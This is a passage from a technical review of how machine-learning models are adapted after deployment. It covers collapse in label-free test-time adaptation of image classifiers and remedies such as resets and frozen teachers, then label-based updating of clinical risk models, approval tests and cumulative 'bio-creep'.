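Wang and colleagues reported a similar contrast in 2020, in which adaptation helped a model that was mostly right at the start and hurt one that was mostly wrong. A model trained on photographs of house numbers misread 18.2 per cent of handwritten digits, and one pass of Tent reduced that to 10.0 per cent. A model trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3 per cent of house numbers, and Tent raised that to 79.8 per cent.

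### How errors feed the next update

Suppose the wildlife camera's model mistakes a few dogs for foxes. The update changes its parameters so that it is more likely to label similar dogs as foxes. It then mislabels more dogs in the next batch and trains on those errors too. Its confidence can rise throughout. *CTTA-T* (2025) reports that errors from pseudo-labels also build up this way in models that process text.

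*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) measured the effective number of classes in a teacher model's pseudo-labels. This number shrank gradually when the classes in the data were balanced, but it shrank rapidly and the model collapsed when the dominant classes kept changing and the model adapted fast. The two tests differed in both the data and the speed of adaptation, so they don't show how much each contributed.

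An owner who sees the model predicting fewer classes still has to find out why. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that without labels it is impossible to determine whether skewed predictions come from collapse or from skewed data. For example, if a camera's model reports only foxes for an hour, the model may have collapsed, or only foxes may have passed the camera.

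### Two clusters, worked through

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, reduced this feedback to a case simple enough to analyse. Each input is a single number from one of two classes. The numbers in each class follow a bell curve, the true centres of the curves are a distance D apart, and class 0 makes up a share p0 of the data. The model stores an estimated centre and spread for each class and starts with the correct values. It then repeats two steps:

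1. It assigns each new input to the class more likely to have produced it.
2. It moves each class's estimated centre a fraction α of the way towards the average of the inputs it has just assigned to that class.

Now suppose the model wrongly assigns some class 1 inputs to class 0, but never the reverse. Let e be the share of inputs assigned to class 0 that actually belong to class 1. Hoang and colleagues call e the false negative rate, although that term usually means the share of real positives that a model misses. Let d be the distance from class 0's estimated centre, which drifts, to class 1's fixed true centre.

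A share e of the inputs assigned to class 0 comes from class 1, so their average lies at a distance of (1 − e)D from class 1's centre. The drifting centre moves towards that point. The model assigns a share p0/(1 − e) of all inputs to class 0, because every real member of class 0 is among them and makes up 1 − e of the group. The expected change in d at each update is therefore at most

α × p0/(1 − e) × [(1 − e)D − d] = αp0(D − d/(1 − e)).

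The bound is zero when d = (1 − e)D, and the centre settles there if e stays constant. With D = 2, equal classes, α = 0.05 and e = 0.1, the first update changes d by 0.05 × 0.5 × (2 − 2/0.9), or about −0.006. Later steps shrink as d approaches 1.8.

| Share of wrong inputs in class 0 (e) | Resting distance (d) | Share of all inputs assigned to class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 56% |
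| 0.3 | 1.4 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 100% |

In the last row, class 0's centre has moved to the middle of the data, and the model now assigns every input to that class. The value of e can't go any higher, because only half of the data belongs to class 1.

A steady error rate thus does bounded damage. The centre moves further only if e exceeds 1 − d/D, which is 0.1 when d is 1.8 and 0.3 when d is 1.4. The model collapses if e keeps rising until it reaches class 1's share of the data.

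The update rate α affects how fast the centre moves but not where it stops. With e = 0.1, the centre covers half the distance to its resting point in about 25 updates if α is 0.05, and in about 250 if α is 0.005. Slow updates delay the shift, as they do with a slowly averaged teacher.

The error rate can rise without any new cause. As class 0's centre moves towards class 1 and its estimated spread widens to include the stray inputs, the model assigns more of class 1 to it. Hoang and colleagues simulated this with 6,000 inputs in batches of ten. At each step they switched 10 per cent of the correctly assigned class 1 inputs to class 0. The switching rate never changed, but e climbed until the model assigned every input to class 0. Without the switching, the model remained stable. An owner therefore can't assume that a constant fault, such as a scratch on a lens, will cause a constant error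 rate in a model that keeps adapting.

The analysis simplifies by treating the misassigned inputs as typical members of class 1. A real model's mistakes tend to lie near the boundary and would pull the centre less. The analysis also assumes that the mix of classes is fixed and that errors occur in only one direction.

Even so, Hoang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a real image classifier that adapted to the same degraded photographs 20 times over. By the end, it labelled almost every animal as a deer and vehicles as airplanes. Classes with similar representations in the source model were more likely to merge. An owner can measure that similarity before deployment, and should worry most about similar classes that would cause serious harm if confused.

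Collapse is usually judged by comparing a model's accuracy with the source model's. Hoang and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a model has collapsed when the probability that it predicts some class falls to zero even though the class still occurs. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease and an adapting model stops predicting it, the model misses every patient who has it but can still be 98 per cent accurate. That may be higher than the source model's accuracy, in which case the usual comparison would not detect the collapse.

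In the two-cluster case, a class that no longer receives any inputs has no data for correcting its centre. Hoang and colleagues think further adaptation cannot reverse this kind of collapse, and say the only remedy is to restore the source model's parameters. An owner can do that only if they kept a copy of them.

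## What long tests of adaptation without labels found

Early tests of test-time adaptation were unlikely to reveal collapse because researchers kept resetting the model. They typically used ImageNet-C, a set of photographs of 1,000 types of object degraded by 15 corruptions such as blur, snow and noise. They adapted the source model to one corruption at one severity, measured its accuracy, then restored its original parameters before the next test. A model in a working camera is not reset unless the camera's owner arranges it.

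Later tests joined the 15 corruptions into one sequence of 750,000 images and ran the model through it without a break. Press and colleagues showed in their 2023 paper *RDumb* that this was still too short, because one method was getting worse when the sequence ended but hadn't yet fallen below the unadapted model. Some corruptions are also much harder than others, so accuracy rose and fell sharply as the corruption changed, and these swings hid any slower decline. Each change was also sudden, unlike the gradual buildup of dust on a lens.

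### Ten times as many images

Press and colleagues therefore built a test with 7.5 million images in each run. Each image has two corruptions, and over successive images one gradually fades while the other grows. To keep the difficulty constant within each run, they measured the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, on each combination of corruptions and severities, then chose a sequence of combinations on which its accuracy barely changed. The test has three levels of difficulty, and the nine runs at each level differ in the order of the corruptions and the speed of change.

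The table shows the average percentage of images that ResNet-50 classified correctly. EATA, one of the methods in the poisoning experiments, skips unreliable inputs and adds a penalty when parameters move away from their source values. ETA is the same method without the penalty.

| Method | 750,000 images | 7.5 million, easy | 7.5 million, medium | 7.5 million, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
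| Recalculated averages only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| ETA, reset every 1,000 steps | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

An owner who saw only the first column would have had good reason to choose ETA, which more than doubled the unadapted model's accuracy. At the medium level of the long test, ETA classified about one image in 90 correctly. CoTTA, whose slowly changing teacher was meant to prevent this kind of failure, also fell below the unadapted model at every level of the long test.

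Recalculating the averages in the normalisation layers never made this network worse than leaving it alone. Each batch's averages replace the previous batch's, so errors can't build up. This simple method also beat Tent and CoTTA on every long test, but it needs batches with a good mixture of classes.

EATA stayed stable on ResNet-50 but not on every network. Press and colleagues also tried it on a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches. On the 750,000-image test it scored 44.4 per cent against 40.1 for the unadapted transformer, but on the medium long test it scored 38.5 against 42.0, and strengthening its penalty didn't help. An owner who switches networks therefore can't assume that an adaptation method will stay stable.

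### Resetting the model

The last row of the table is RDumb, which Press and colleagues named for its simplicity. It adapts the model with ETA and restores the source parameters after every 1,000 batches. This works because ETA's accuracy rises quickly and declines slowly. On the corruptions that the researchers set aside for choosing the reset interval, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 batches, so predictions are poor for only a short time after each reset.

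Resets limit how long errors can build up, but they don't guarantee that adaptation helps. On the hard test, one of the nine networks that Press and colleagues tried scored 8.0 per cent when it adapted with resets and 9.3 per cent without adaptation. Resetting on a fixed schedule can also discard useful learning just before it is needed, or leave a failing model in place for hundreds of batches.

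An owner might prefer to reset only when the model shows signs of collapse. The size of its parameters won't give enough warning, because Press and colleagues found that it shot up only after accuracy had already fallen. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* instead uses the tendency of a collapsing model to predict only a few classes. For each batch, the method averages the model's scores for each class, converts the averages into probabilities p_c, and calculates

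C = Σ p_c log p_c.

This is the entropy formula without its minus sign, so C rises as the predictions become more concentrated. For the wildlife camera's three classes, C is −1.10 when they are equally likely and −0.39 when fox has 90 per cent of the probability and the other two have 5 per cent each. When C exceeds its running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. It resets more layers if C is far above the average.

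The researchers added these resets to ROID, a method that continually blends the adapted parameters with the source model's. On the hard test, ROID scored 12.5 per cent without resets, 15.4 with a reset every 1,000 batches and 22.2 with the triggered resets. The new method also tries to recover useful learning after a reset, so better timing doesn't explain the whole gain. In a smaller comparison, the complete method scored 21.4 per cent, compared with 17.2 when the resets followed a fixed schedule and 16.0 when each triggered reset restored every layer.

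Several foxes in a row in front of the camera would also raise C and could trigger a reset that the model didn't need. The researchers tested this by lowering the threshold to cause more needless resets, and accuracy improved. They argue that adapting to a batch with such one-sided predictions would have made the model worse anyway. This was a single run, but it suggests that needless resets do little harm when the model can adapt again quickly.

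Triggered resets seem most useful when conditions change quickly or unpredictably. In a version of the hard test where corruptions lasted for irregular periods, scheduled resets slightly lowered ROID's accuracy, from 16.5 to 16.0 per cent, while triggered resets raised it to 21.6. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) used a different trigger, resetting the model when its entropy was unusually far from the recent average. Over nine medium runs of a million images each, this method scored 44.2 per cent, against 41.6 for scheduled resets. The gain was 5.7 points when the corruptions changed fastest and 0.5 when they changed slowest.

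### Freezing the teacher

Another way to stop errors building up is to keep the source model as a permanent teacher. In September 2026, Sójka and colleagues compared this with the usual slowly averaged teacher. They used CoTTA's training objective without its other safeguards and ran ResNet-50 through the ImageNet-C corruptions once and then 20 times in a row.

After one pass, the student with the averaged teacher scored 27.3 per cent and the one with the frozen teacher scored 28.8. Over 20 passes, the student with the averaged teacher scored 7.9 per cent on average and the one with the frozen teacher scored 31.3, while a model with no adaptation scored 18.0. A test that stopped after one pass would have missed nearly all of the difference between the two students.

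Sójka and colleagues explain the result by splitting each change to the student's parameters into two parts:

θ_n = θ_{n−1} + d_n + ε_n.

Here d_n is the step that correct labels would have produced, and ε_n is the error caused by the teacher's wrong labels. An averaged teacher incorporates these errors, so its labels get worse and the next ε is larger. This feedback doesn't occur with a frozen teacher, because the errors don't change it.

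They checked this by counting images that the source model had classified correctly but the adapted student got wrong. The share of such images rose over time in most experiments with averaged teachers, but stayed constant when the teachers were frozen.

The student can learn from a teacher that never changes because the two see differently altered versions of each image, and the student learns to give the same answer despite the alterations. In this experiment, freezing the teacher prevented the harm from training, but training added nothing of value. The frozen teacher still recalculated its averages for each batch, and a model that did only that, with no training, scored 31.4 per cent on the same 20 passes.

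A different objective, which trains the student to represent two altered versions of the same image similarly and different images differently, did better. The student averaged 36.9 per cent over the 20 passes with a frozen teacher, about five points more than recalculated averages alone, but 22.1 per cent with an averaged teacher.

Sójka and colleagues then froze the teachers in four complete methods, which they tested on five long sequences with two batch sizes. The original method ended up at least one point less accurate than the unadapted model in 21 of the 40 combinations, compared with three when the teacher was frozen.

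Freezing can also prevent useful learning. The complete CoTTA method scored 52.8 per cent over the 20 passes with its usual teacher, the best result of any method in that test, but only 35.4 per cent with a frozen one. On the test that Press and colleagues designed, the frozen teacher did better, scoring 26.3 per cent against 8.3 per cent for the usual one. A good result over 20 passes may not last. When the researchers made CoTTA's teacher change ten times more slowly, it beat the frozen teacher over 20 passes but fell well below it over 100.

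### When the source model also fails

Resets and frozen teachers both rely on the source model being worth returning to. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (preprint, May 2026) questions whether it is. On the hard test, the ResNet-50 source model is right about 1 per cent of the time, yet many methods still pull the adapted model back towards it as strongly as ever.

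The preprint's most striking evidence comes from a vision transformer on the hard test, where triggered resets made ROID much worse. However, *When and Where to Reset Matters* reports the opposite for the same type of network, the same adaptation method and the same triggered resets. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Vision transformer, hard test | Preprint: 50,000 images per run | *When and Where to Reset Matters*: about 7 million |
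|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| ROID without resets | 24.0 | 14.3 |
| ROID, reset every 1,000 batches | 23.5 | 25.7 |
| ROID, triggered resets | 16.0 | 28.1 |

Run length may explain the second row, because ROID without resets could have done well at first and collapsed later, but it doesn't explain why triggered resets did so badly in the short runs. The preprint's error rates also ranged from about 58 to 100 per cent across its nine runs. Its own method, which also uses triggered resets, trailed ROID without resets by 7 points, but that difference could plausibly be chance (p = 0.052). The longer runs are better evidence about a model that will stay in service, so the preprint is a reason for testing resets on the network in question rather than avoiding them.

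In a more controlled experiment in the preprint, the researchers tested how much the quality of the source matters by adding random noise to the parameters of a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes. With moderate noise, the source was 75 per cent accurate on clean photographs, and ROID with triggered resets had an error rate of 18 per cent on degraded ones. With more noise, the source's accuracy fell to 10 per cent, no better than guessing, but the adapted model's error rate rose only to 27 per cent, much less than the source's accuracy would suggest. The noise had probably created a mismatch between the parameters and the stored averages, which adaptation recalculates.

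To reduce such harm, the preprint weakens the pull when the source is uncertain. It multiplies the pull by 1 minus the source's normalized entropy, so the pull is zero when the source is completely uncertain. On the hard test, this left the pull at about a quarter of its normal strength. But this change contributed only about 0.04 points of the complete method's 1.05-point improvement. Most of the rest came from averaging the predictions for each image and its mirror image.

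Entropy can't reveal a source that is confidently wrong, either. When the researchers scrambled the source's class labels, which left it confident but wrong, their method did 1.1 points worse on the vision transformer than the version without it.

### Small shifts, small losses

Most owners will face mild changes more often than changes that leave the source model right 1 per cent of the time. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested 15 corruptions at five severities, 75 conditions in all, on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10-C. They restarted each method from the source model for every condition.

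Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average, and recalculating the averages alone raised it by 12.2. The benefit grew with severity. Tent raised accuracy from 86.9 to 90.9 per cent at the mildest level, and from 56.5 to 81.4 per cent at the most severe. On the hardest condition, a severe form of noise, accuracy rose from 27 to 67 per cent.

Each method did worse than the unadapted model in six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mostly slight changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the source model was already right at least 90 per cent of the time. Tent's loss at the mildest change in brightness was 1.14 points. If a camera faced that change most of the time and the most severe corruptions otherwise, with their average gain of 24.9 points, Tent would pay off when severe conditions made up more than

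1.14 / (1.14 + 24.9) ≈ 4.4 per cent

of the images. That assumes a fresh start for each condition, as in the experiment. A model that kept running could bring the effects of one condition into the next.

The researchers also ran each method through 256 batches without a reset and saw no collapse. But 256 batches is about a quarter of the interval between RDumb's resets, and Press and colleagues' runs lasted about 117,000 batches, so this result is weak evidence about long use.

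### Choosing settings without labels

All these methods have settings whose best values depend on the data. Setting the learning rate too high is especially dangerous. When Sójka and colleagues multiplied it by ten, the complete CoTTA method's score fell from 52.8 to 4.1 per cent over the 20 passes. With a frozen teacher, it fell from 35.4 to 25.7 per cent, which was still above the unadapted model.

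A setting that works for one task can make a method nearly ineffective in another. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests, EATA was about as accurate as recalculating averages alone, as if its training did almost nothing. They suspect that its filters discarded too many images, and a setting they report makes this likely. EATA skips an image if the cosine similarity between the model's output and its average output so far is above a cut-off. This similarity is 0 for outputs with no class in common and 1 for identical ones. The cut-off was 0.05, so EATA would skip images even when their outputs were only slightly similar to the average.

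If the model is certain of one class and its average output is spread evenly over K classes, the similarity between the two is 1/√K. With 1,000 classes this is 0.03, which is below the cut-off of 0.05, so EATA trains on the image. With ten classes it is 0.32, so EATA skips the image, along with almost every other confident prediction. Press and colleagues used the same cut-off for 1,000 classes, where it doesn't cause this problem. An owner who copied it to a ten-class task would get no error message, and without labels might never notice that the method had stopped learning.

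Researchers can avoid such mistakes because they know the correct answers. Press and colleagues chose their reset interval by measuring accuracy on four corruptions left out of the main test. *When and Where to Reset Matters* took its settings from a small part of one hard run and used them everywhere. Mishra compared three trigger thresholds on the same benchmark as the main results and reports the best one, which may slightly overstate how well the method works.

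An owner with only unlabelled inputs can't do any of this, and Sójka and colleagues call the choice of settings an open challenge. Until someone solves it, a method that still works well with poorly chosen settings is more useful than one with a slightly higher best score. Scheduled resets do well by this standard. When Press and colleagues varied the reset interval from 125 to 2,000 batches, accuracy stayed between 42.1 and 46.7 per cent. Freezing the teacher also removes the need to choose how fast it changes.

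### From corrupted photographs to real use

A long test on corrupted photographs can show that a method is unsafe to leave running, since one collapse is enough to disprove a claim of stability. Passing is weaker evidence, partly because the same number of images covers very different lengths of time in different settings. A video camera recording 30 images a second produces 7.5 million in under three days, while a hospital taking 200 X-rays a day would need about a century.

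The hospital shouldn't conclude that adaptation is safe, because errors build up with each update. If its model adapted after every X-ray instead of every 64, it would make 117,000 updates in about 19 months. Single-image updates are also less reliable, so problems could appear sooner.

The accuracy levels are also unrealistic. Few owners would keep using a model that was right 34 per cent of the time, let alone 2 per cent, and raising its accuracy to 49 per cent wouldn't make it fit for most purposes. The large gains come mainly from conditions in which an owner would already want to withdraw the model.

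Benchmarks usually present the classes in random order, but images from real cameras and clinics don't arrive that way. In the preprint's ten-class experiment with the better source, the adapted model's error rate was 18 per cent on shuffled images and 77 per cent when images of the same class tended to arrive together. A locked model's error rate would have been the same in either order.

Adaptation may also help less with other kinds of shift. Sójka and colleagues took a network trained on photographs and tested it on other kinds of picture, such as drawings. Without adaptation, it scored 54.7 per cent. With batches of 64, recalculating the network's internal averages made almost no difference, while the best method raised the score to 64.4 per cent and Tent lowered it to 18.4 per cent. Recalculating averages can correct for a noisy sensor, but drawings differ from photographs in more than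 the average and spread of the values they produce inside the network.

Tests on medical images show most clearly why it is risky to rely on an average result. In tissue-slide tests by Nielen and colleagues, adapting the same source model with the same method produced a nearly unbiased model at one hospital and a model that missed every tumour at another.

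## Updating with labels and human approval

Labels from the new hospitals would have shown which adapted tissue-slide model worked and which one missed every tumour. An owner with labels can use some to correct the model and the rest to test the new version. A person can then decide whether to release it. This takes longer than adapting without labels, and the owner still has to decide how much of the model to change.

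### From the smallest update to the largest

Most of the evidence comes from clinical risk models. Such a model typically gives weights to a patient's age, test results and other details, and adds them up to get the log-odds of an outcome, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk. Owners commonly use one of these updates:

- Correct the intercept: L_new = a + L.
- Correct the intercept and slope: L_new = a + bL.
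- Refit the model: L_new = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, with every weight estimated again.

Correcting the intercept shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so that the average prediction matches the outcome's current rate. Suppose a model predicts an average death rate of 17.8 per cent, but the actual rate has fallen to 13.2 per cent. The correction a is then roughly −0.35, which multiplies everyone's odds by 0.70. A predicted risk of 40 per cent becomes 32 per cent, and a risk of 10 per cent becomes 7 per cent.

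Correcting the slope, b, also stretches or shrinks the differences between patients' predictions. If the predictions are too extreme, b is less than 1 and brings them closer together. Neither correction changes how the model ranks patients, as long as b is positive, so neither can repair a model that ranks them badly.

Small corrections are sometimes enough. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2026) cites an American intensive-care model that predicted more than twice the actual death rate for Japanese patients and became more accurate after recalibration on Japanese data. But in the paper's own simulations, correcting the intercept worked poorly when the relation between particular inputs and the outcome had changed.

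Suppose, for example, that half of a clinic's patients have diabetes and a 20 per cent risk of a heart attack, and the other half have a 10 per cent risk. A new drug then halves the risk for patients with diabetes, so everyone's risk is 10 per cent. Correcting the model's intercept makes its average prediction right, but the model then predicts a risk of 13.5 per cent for patients with diabetes and 6.5 per cent for the others. The update makes the model underestimate the risk for patients without diabetes, which it had predicted correctly before.

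Refitting could fix this because it can change the weight for diabetes separately, but it has to estimate many more numbers, and it ignores what the old model learned unless the owner includes old data. Bayesian updating is a compromise that starts from the old weights and moves them only as far as the new data justify. If the old weight for diabetes is 0.80 with a standard error of 0.1, and refitting on the latest quarter alone gives 0.20 with a standard error of 0.3, a Bayesian update that slightly discounts the old evidence gives about 0.73.

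### A test for the smallest sufficient update

A refitted model nearly always fits the update data better than a corrected one, because it has more freedom to do so. The owner therefore needs to know whether the improvement is more than chance would produce. The closed testing procedure, which Vergouwe and colleagues proposed, works like this:

1. Refit the model and compare it with the original on the new cases. If the improvement could easily be chance, keep the original.
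2. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with the intercept-corrected one. If the improvement could be chance, use the intercept correction.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the model whose intercept and slope have both changed. If the improvement could be chance, use that model.
4. Otherwise, use the refitted model.

The usual measure of improvement is twice the difference in log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the outcomes that occurred. For a model with 15 parameters, the refit must beat the original by more than 25.0 to pass at the 5 per cent level. It must beat the intercept-corrected model by more than 23.7 and the other corrected model by more than 22.4. If the refit beats the original by 30 but the intercept-corrected model by only 20, the owner corrects only the intercept, because 20 is below the 23.7 threshold.

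### Lung transplants

The clearest direct comparison is by Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*. They built a model on 2,853 American lung transplants from 2007 to 2009 to predict which patients would die within a year. They then updated it every quarter over 10,948 transplants from 2010 to 2015, testing each version on the next quarter's patients. The death rate fell from 17.8 per cent in the first period to 13.2 per cent in the second.

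The table shows the results when the researchers updated on the latest quarter alone and on the latest two years.

| Strategy | AUROC: one quarter, two years | Calibration slope: one quarter, two years |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.603, 0.603 | 0.79, 0.79 |
| Correct the intercept | 0.605, 0.608 | 0.76, 0.80 |
| Correct intercept and slope | 0.601, 0.607 | 0.77, 0.92 |
| Let the test choose | 0.575, 0.600 | 0.12, 0.64 |
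| Refit | 0.570, 0.602 | 0.02, 0.76 |

Refitting on one quarter of data was worse than leaving the model unchanged on both measures. The refitted model's calibration slope was 0.02, meaning that differences in predicted risk were almost unrelated to differences in real risk. This is because a quarter had only about 60 deaths to estimate the model's 15 parameters, or about four deaths per parameter. Two years of data provided about 32 deaths per parameter, and the refitted model then ranked patients about as well as the unchanged model.

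Intercept correction was the safest choice. It lowered the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.113 even with one quarter of data, and each update re-estimated only the intercept. The intercept mattered most here because the main change was in the overall death rate. The model's AUROC stayed at about 0.6, so even a well-calibrated version was poor at predicting who would die.

The test for the smallest sufficient update gave disappointing results when run on one quarter's data at a time. It made 12 updates in 24 quarters, and five of them were full refits. This is probably because its thresholds rely on a large number of cases, so the test accepts a refit too easily when there are only 60 deaths. An owner who uses it should also set a minimum number of outcomes for refitting.

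Schnellinger and colleagues write in their summary that more frequent updating worked better whatever the strategy, but their results for refitting contradict this. AUROC was 0.570 when the model was refitted every quarter and 0.601 when it was refitted every two years on all the data since the last refit. The comparison also gives updating an unrealistic advantage. They used the outcomes of one quarter's transplants to update the model for the next quarter, but a hospital can't know who survived a year until the year is over. In practice, the model's owner would have to use data at least a year older.

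### When nothing has changed

Updating a good model can make it worse if conditions are stable. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (Tanner, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which the share of people who had the event stayed at 5 per cent a year. Every updating method gave worse calibration than not updating. When the rate fell from 5 to 2 per cent or rose from 5 to 8 per cent, every method gave better calibration than the unchanged model.

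The harm in the stable case comes from sampling error. If an update dataset contains D events, chance typically moves the observed rate by about 1/√D of its true value. One of the simulated designs added 1,000 people a month and followed them to the end of the quarter, which gives about 25 events. Correcting the intercept with those data would typically introduce an error of about 20 per cent, so the correction is likely to help only if the true rate has moved by more than that. Deaths after lung transplants fell by about 25 per cent, and each quarter had enough deaths to bring the typical error down to about 13 per cent, which helps to explain why correction worked there.

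Small corrections were not enough when Tanner and colleagues simulated a new treatment that reached more patients each quarter. In the design with new patients each month, the unchanged model ended up predicting about three times as many events as occurred. Correcting the intercept quarterly reduced this to 1.3 to 1.4 times. Refitting and Bayesian updating came within about 2 per cent of the actual number because they could add the treatment as an input. But in a variant where some people also had an uncommon illness, refitting was impossible in most simulated datasets because too few people had both the illness and the treatment.

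Recent data can also be a poor guide to the next few months. Tanner and colleagues tried the same methods on a model of Covid deaths, using British health records of a million people. They corrected the model's intercept on data up to October 2020, before the winter wave. The corrected model's calibration intercept that winter was 3.16, which implies roughly 24 times as many deaths as it predicted. The original model from the spring was too low by a factor of about 1.8. Refitting and Bayesian updating did much better that winter when they could use regional case rates as an input. In the following period, the original model had the best calibration intercept.

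### Updating only when performance falls

One way to avoid needless updates is to wait until monitoring detects a decline in performance. According to Elayan and colleagues, Davis and others compared this approach with yearly retraining for a national model that predicts acute kidney injury. The version retrained each year on the previous year's data performed worse than the version updated only in response to monitoring. The monitored version also kept using older data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from better timing.

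Some of the same researchers later tested surveillance on a much larger scale. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained three models on operations in US veterans' hospitals in 2013 and monitored the models on about 1.6 million more operations up to 2023. When calibration got worse, they used a test to choose between keeping the model, correcting its intercept, correcting its intercept and slope, and recalibrating it more flexibly. Over ten years, they updated the model for deaths twice, the one for pneumonia four times and the one for readmissions six times.

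These few updates kept the death and pneumonia models calibrated, but didn't restore their accuracy at a fixed cut-off. For the readmission model they restored both, but it caught a smaller share of readmitted patients than it had at the start, probably because readmissions had become rarer. The original model increasingly overestimated the risk, so it flagged more people and caught more of the true cases. The updates lowered the predictions without moving the cut-off, which reversed this effect. An owner who recalibrates a model should therefore reconsider the cut-off at the same time.

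The updates affected groups of patients differently. The original pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for white patients, and updating improved it for both without closing the gap. The original model's calibration got worse for men but not for women, which narrowed the gap between the sexes. Updating then helped men more, so the gap widened again. That is a poor reason to reject the update, since the gap had narrowed only because the model's calibration for men had worsened. Men had ten times as many operations as women, so a test on all patients together mostly measures how well the model works for men. Davis and colleagues recommend checking groups separately.

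### How much larger models gain

Refitting does better when there are plenty of data. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, trained models of acute kidney injury on admissions to one American medical centre in 2010 and 2011, then tested them on each year up to 2017. Refitting on the test year's own data improved AUROC in nearly every case. The gain tended to grow as the original model aged, but never exceeded 0.051. It would probably be smaller in practice, because the refitted models had learned from other patients in the test year, whose data a hospital wouldn't have in advance.

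The best results came from combining an old model with a new one. The researchers adapted the old model to the new data, trained a separate model on the new data alone, and used a simple regression to decide how much weight to give each model's prediction. The combination beat refitting in every comparison.

Retraining can improve a model more after a change of hospital than after the passage of time. In the chest X-ray experiment in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, retraining on 5,000 images from a new hospital raised AUROC there by 0.075 on average. The smallest gain was from 0.823 to 0.835 and the largest from 0.645 to 0.883. The same retraining caused the large losses at the original hospitals, so it would have been sensible to release each new version only at the hospital whose images it was retrained on.

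One widely noticed result looks wrong when compared with these figures. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts deaths within two weeks among patients at seven Toronto hospitals. When a monitor detected a shift in the data, they retrained the model on labelled patient data from the previous 60 days. They report that during the Covid pandemic this raised AUROC by 0.44 over a locked model, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The 0.44 figure appears in the original article, so it isn't a misquotation.

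A gain of 0.44 in AUROC is barely possible. Even if the updated model had a perfect AUROC of 1, the locked one would have scored 0.56. The article gives AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for different groups of diagnoses. If the updated model had reached 0.87, the locked one would have scored 0.43, worse than chance. No other shift in the article lowered the AUROC by more than 0.26, even for a single group of patients, and the monitor detected a shift around April 2020 but none for the pandemic as a whole. A gain of 0.044 would fit the other evidence, so the decimal point may be misplaced, but that is only a guess.

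The direction of the result is more believable than its size. Subasri and colleagues tuned the length of the data window, the trigger and the amount of training, but the article doesn't describe a separate period for this tuning. If they used the same months to choose the settings and measure the benefit, the benefit will look larger than a hospital could expect. They also found that updates triggered by a shift worked better than updates at fixed intervals, and that training for too long on recent patients made the model forget what it had learned earlier.

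### Live learning at Lyft and Cursor

Companies that get feedback within minutes can update far more often than a hospital. Behdin and colleagues give figures for Cursor's code-completion tool, which handles over 400 million requests a day. The company releases a new version, collects programmers' reactions and trains the next one in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model showed 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

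Programmers therefore accepted about the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones. That is an improvement for the user, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure whether the code is secure, since a programmer can accept code that contains a security flaw.

In 2021, Lyft introduced a system that keeps learning which driver to send to which passenger. Behdin and colleagues credit it with millions of extra rides and over $30 million in extra revenue a year, as well as better pick-up times. Before using it everywhere, Lyft ran switchback experiments, which alternate between the old and new systems and compare the results. These experiments give stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

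Both companies measured commercial outcomes, and their figures show that live learning can work for a business that gets plenty of quick feedback and where a single bad match or suggestion usually does little harm. The figures can't show that live learning is safe, because neither set includes accidents, harmful errors or the worst result for any group of users.

### How approved updates can add up to harm

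Approval tests often allow a new version to be very slightly worse than the old one, since no test can prove that two models are exactly equal. Let A_k be the AUROC of version k, and suppose the rule is

A_k ≥ A_{k−1} − 0.01.

A model that starts at 0.85 can then lose 0.01 at each of ten updates and end at 0.75. The share of patient pairs it ranks in the wrong order rises from 15 to 25 per cent, even though every approval followed the rule. Comparing each version with the original, and requiring A_k ≥ A_0 − 0.01, limits the total loss to 0.01.

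The statisticians Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this problem in 2021 under the name "bio-creep". The term comes from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly less effective than the one it was compared with, until the latest is little better than no treatment. In their simulations, bio-creep happened regularly under simple approval rules that put no limit on the rate of mistakes.

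Harmful updates can also pass by chance, and the risk grows as more are submitted. If a test wrongly passes 5 per cent of harmful updates and a developer submits 20 of them over several years, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Feng, Emerson and Simon designed approval policies that control the rate of bad approvals across the series, and in their simulations these policies still approved most of the useful updates. They assumed that the patient population stayed the same.

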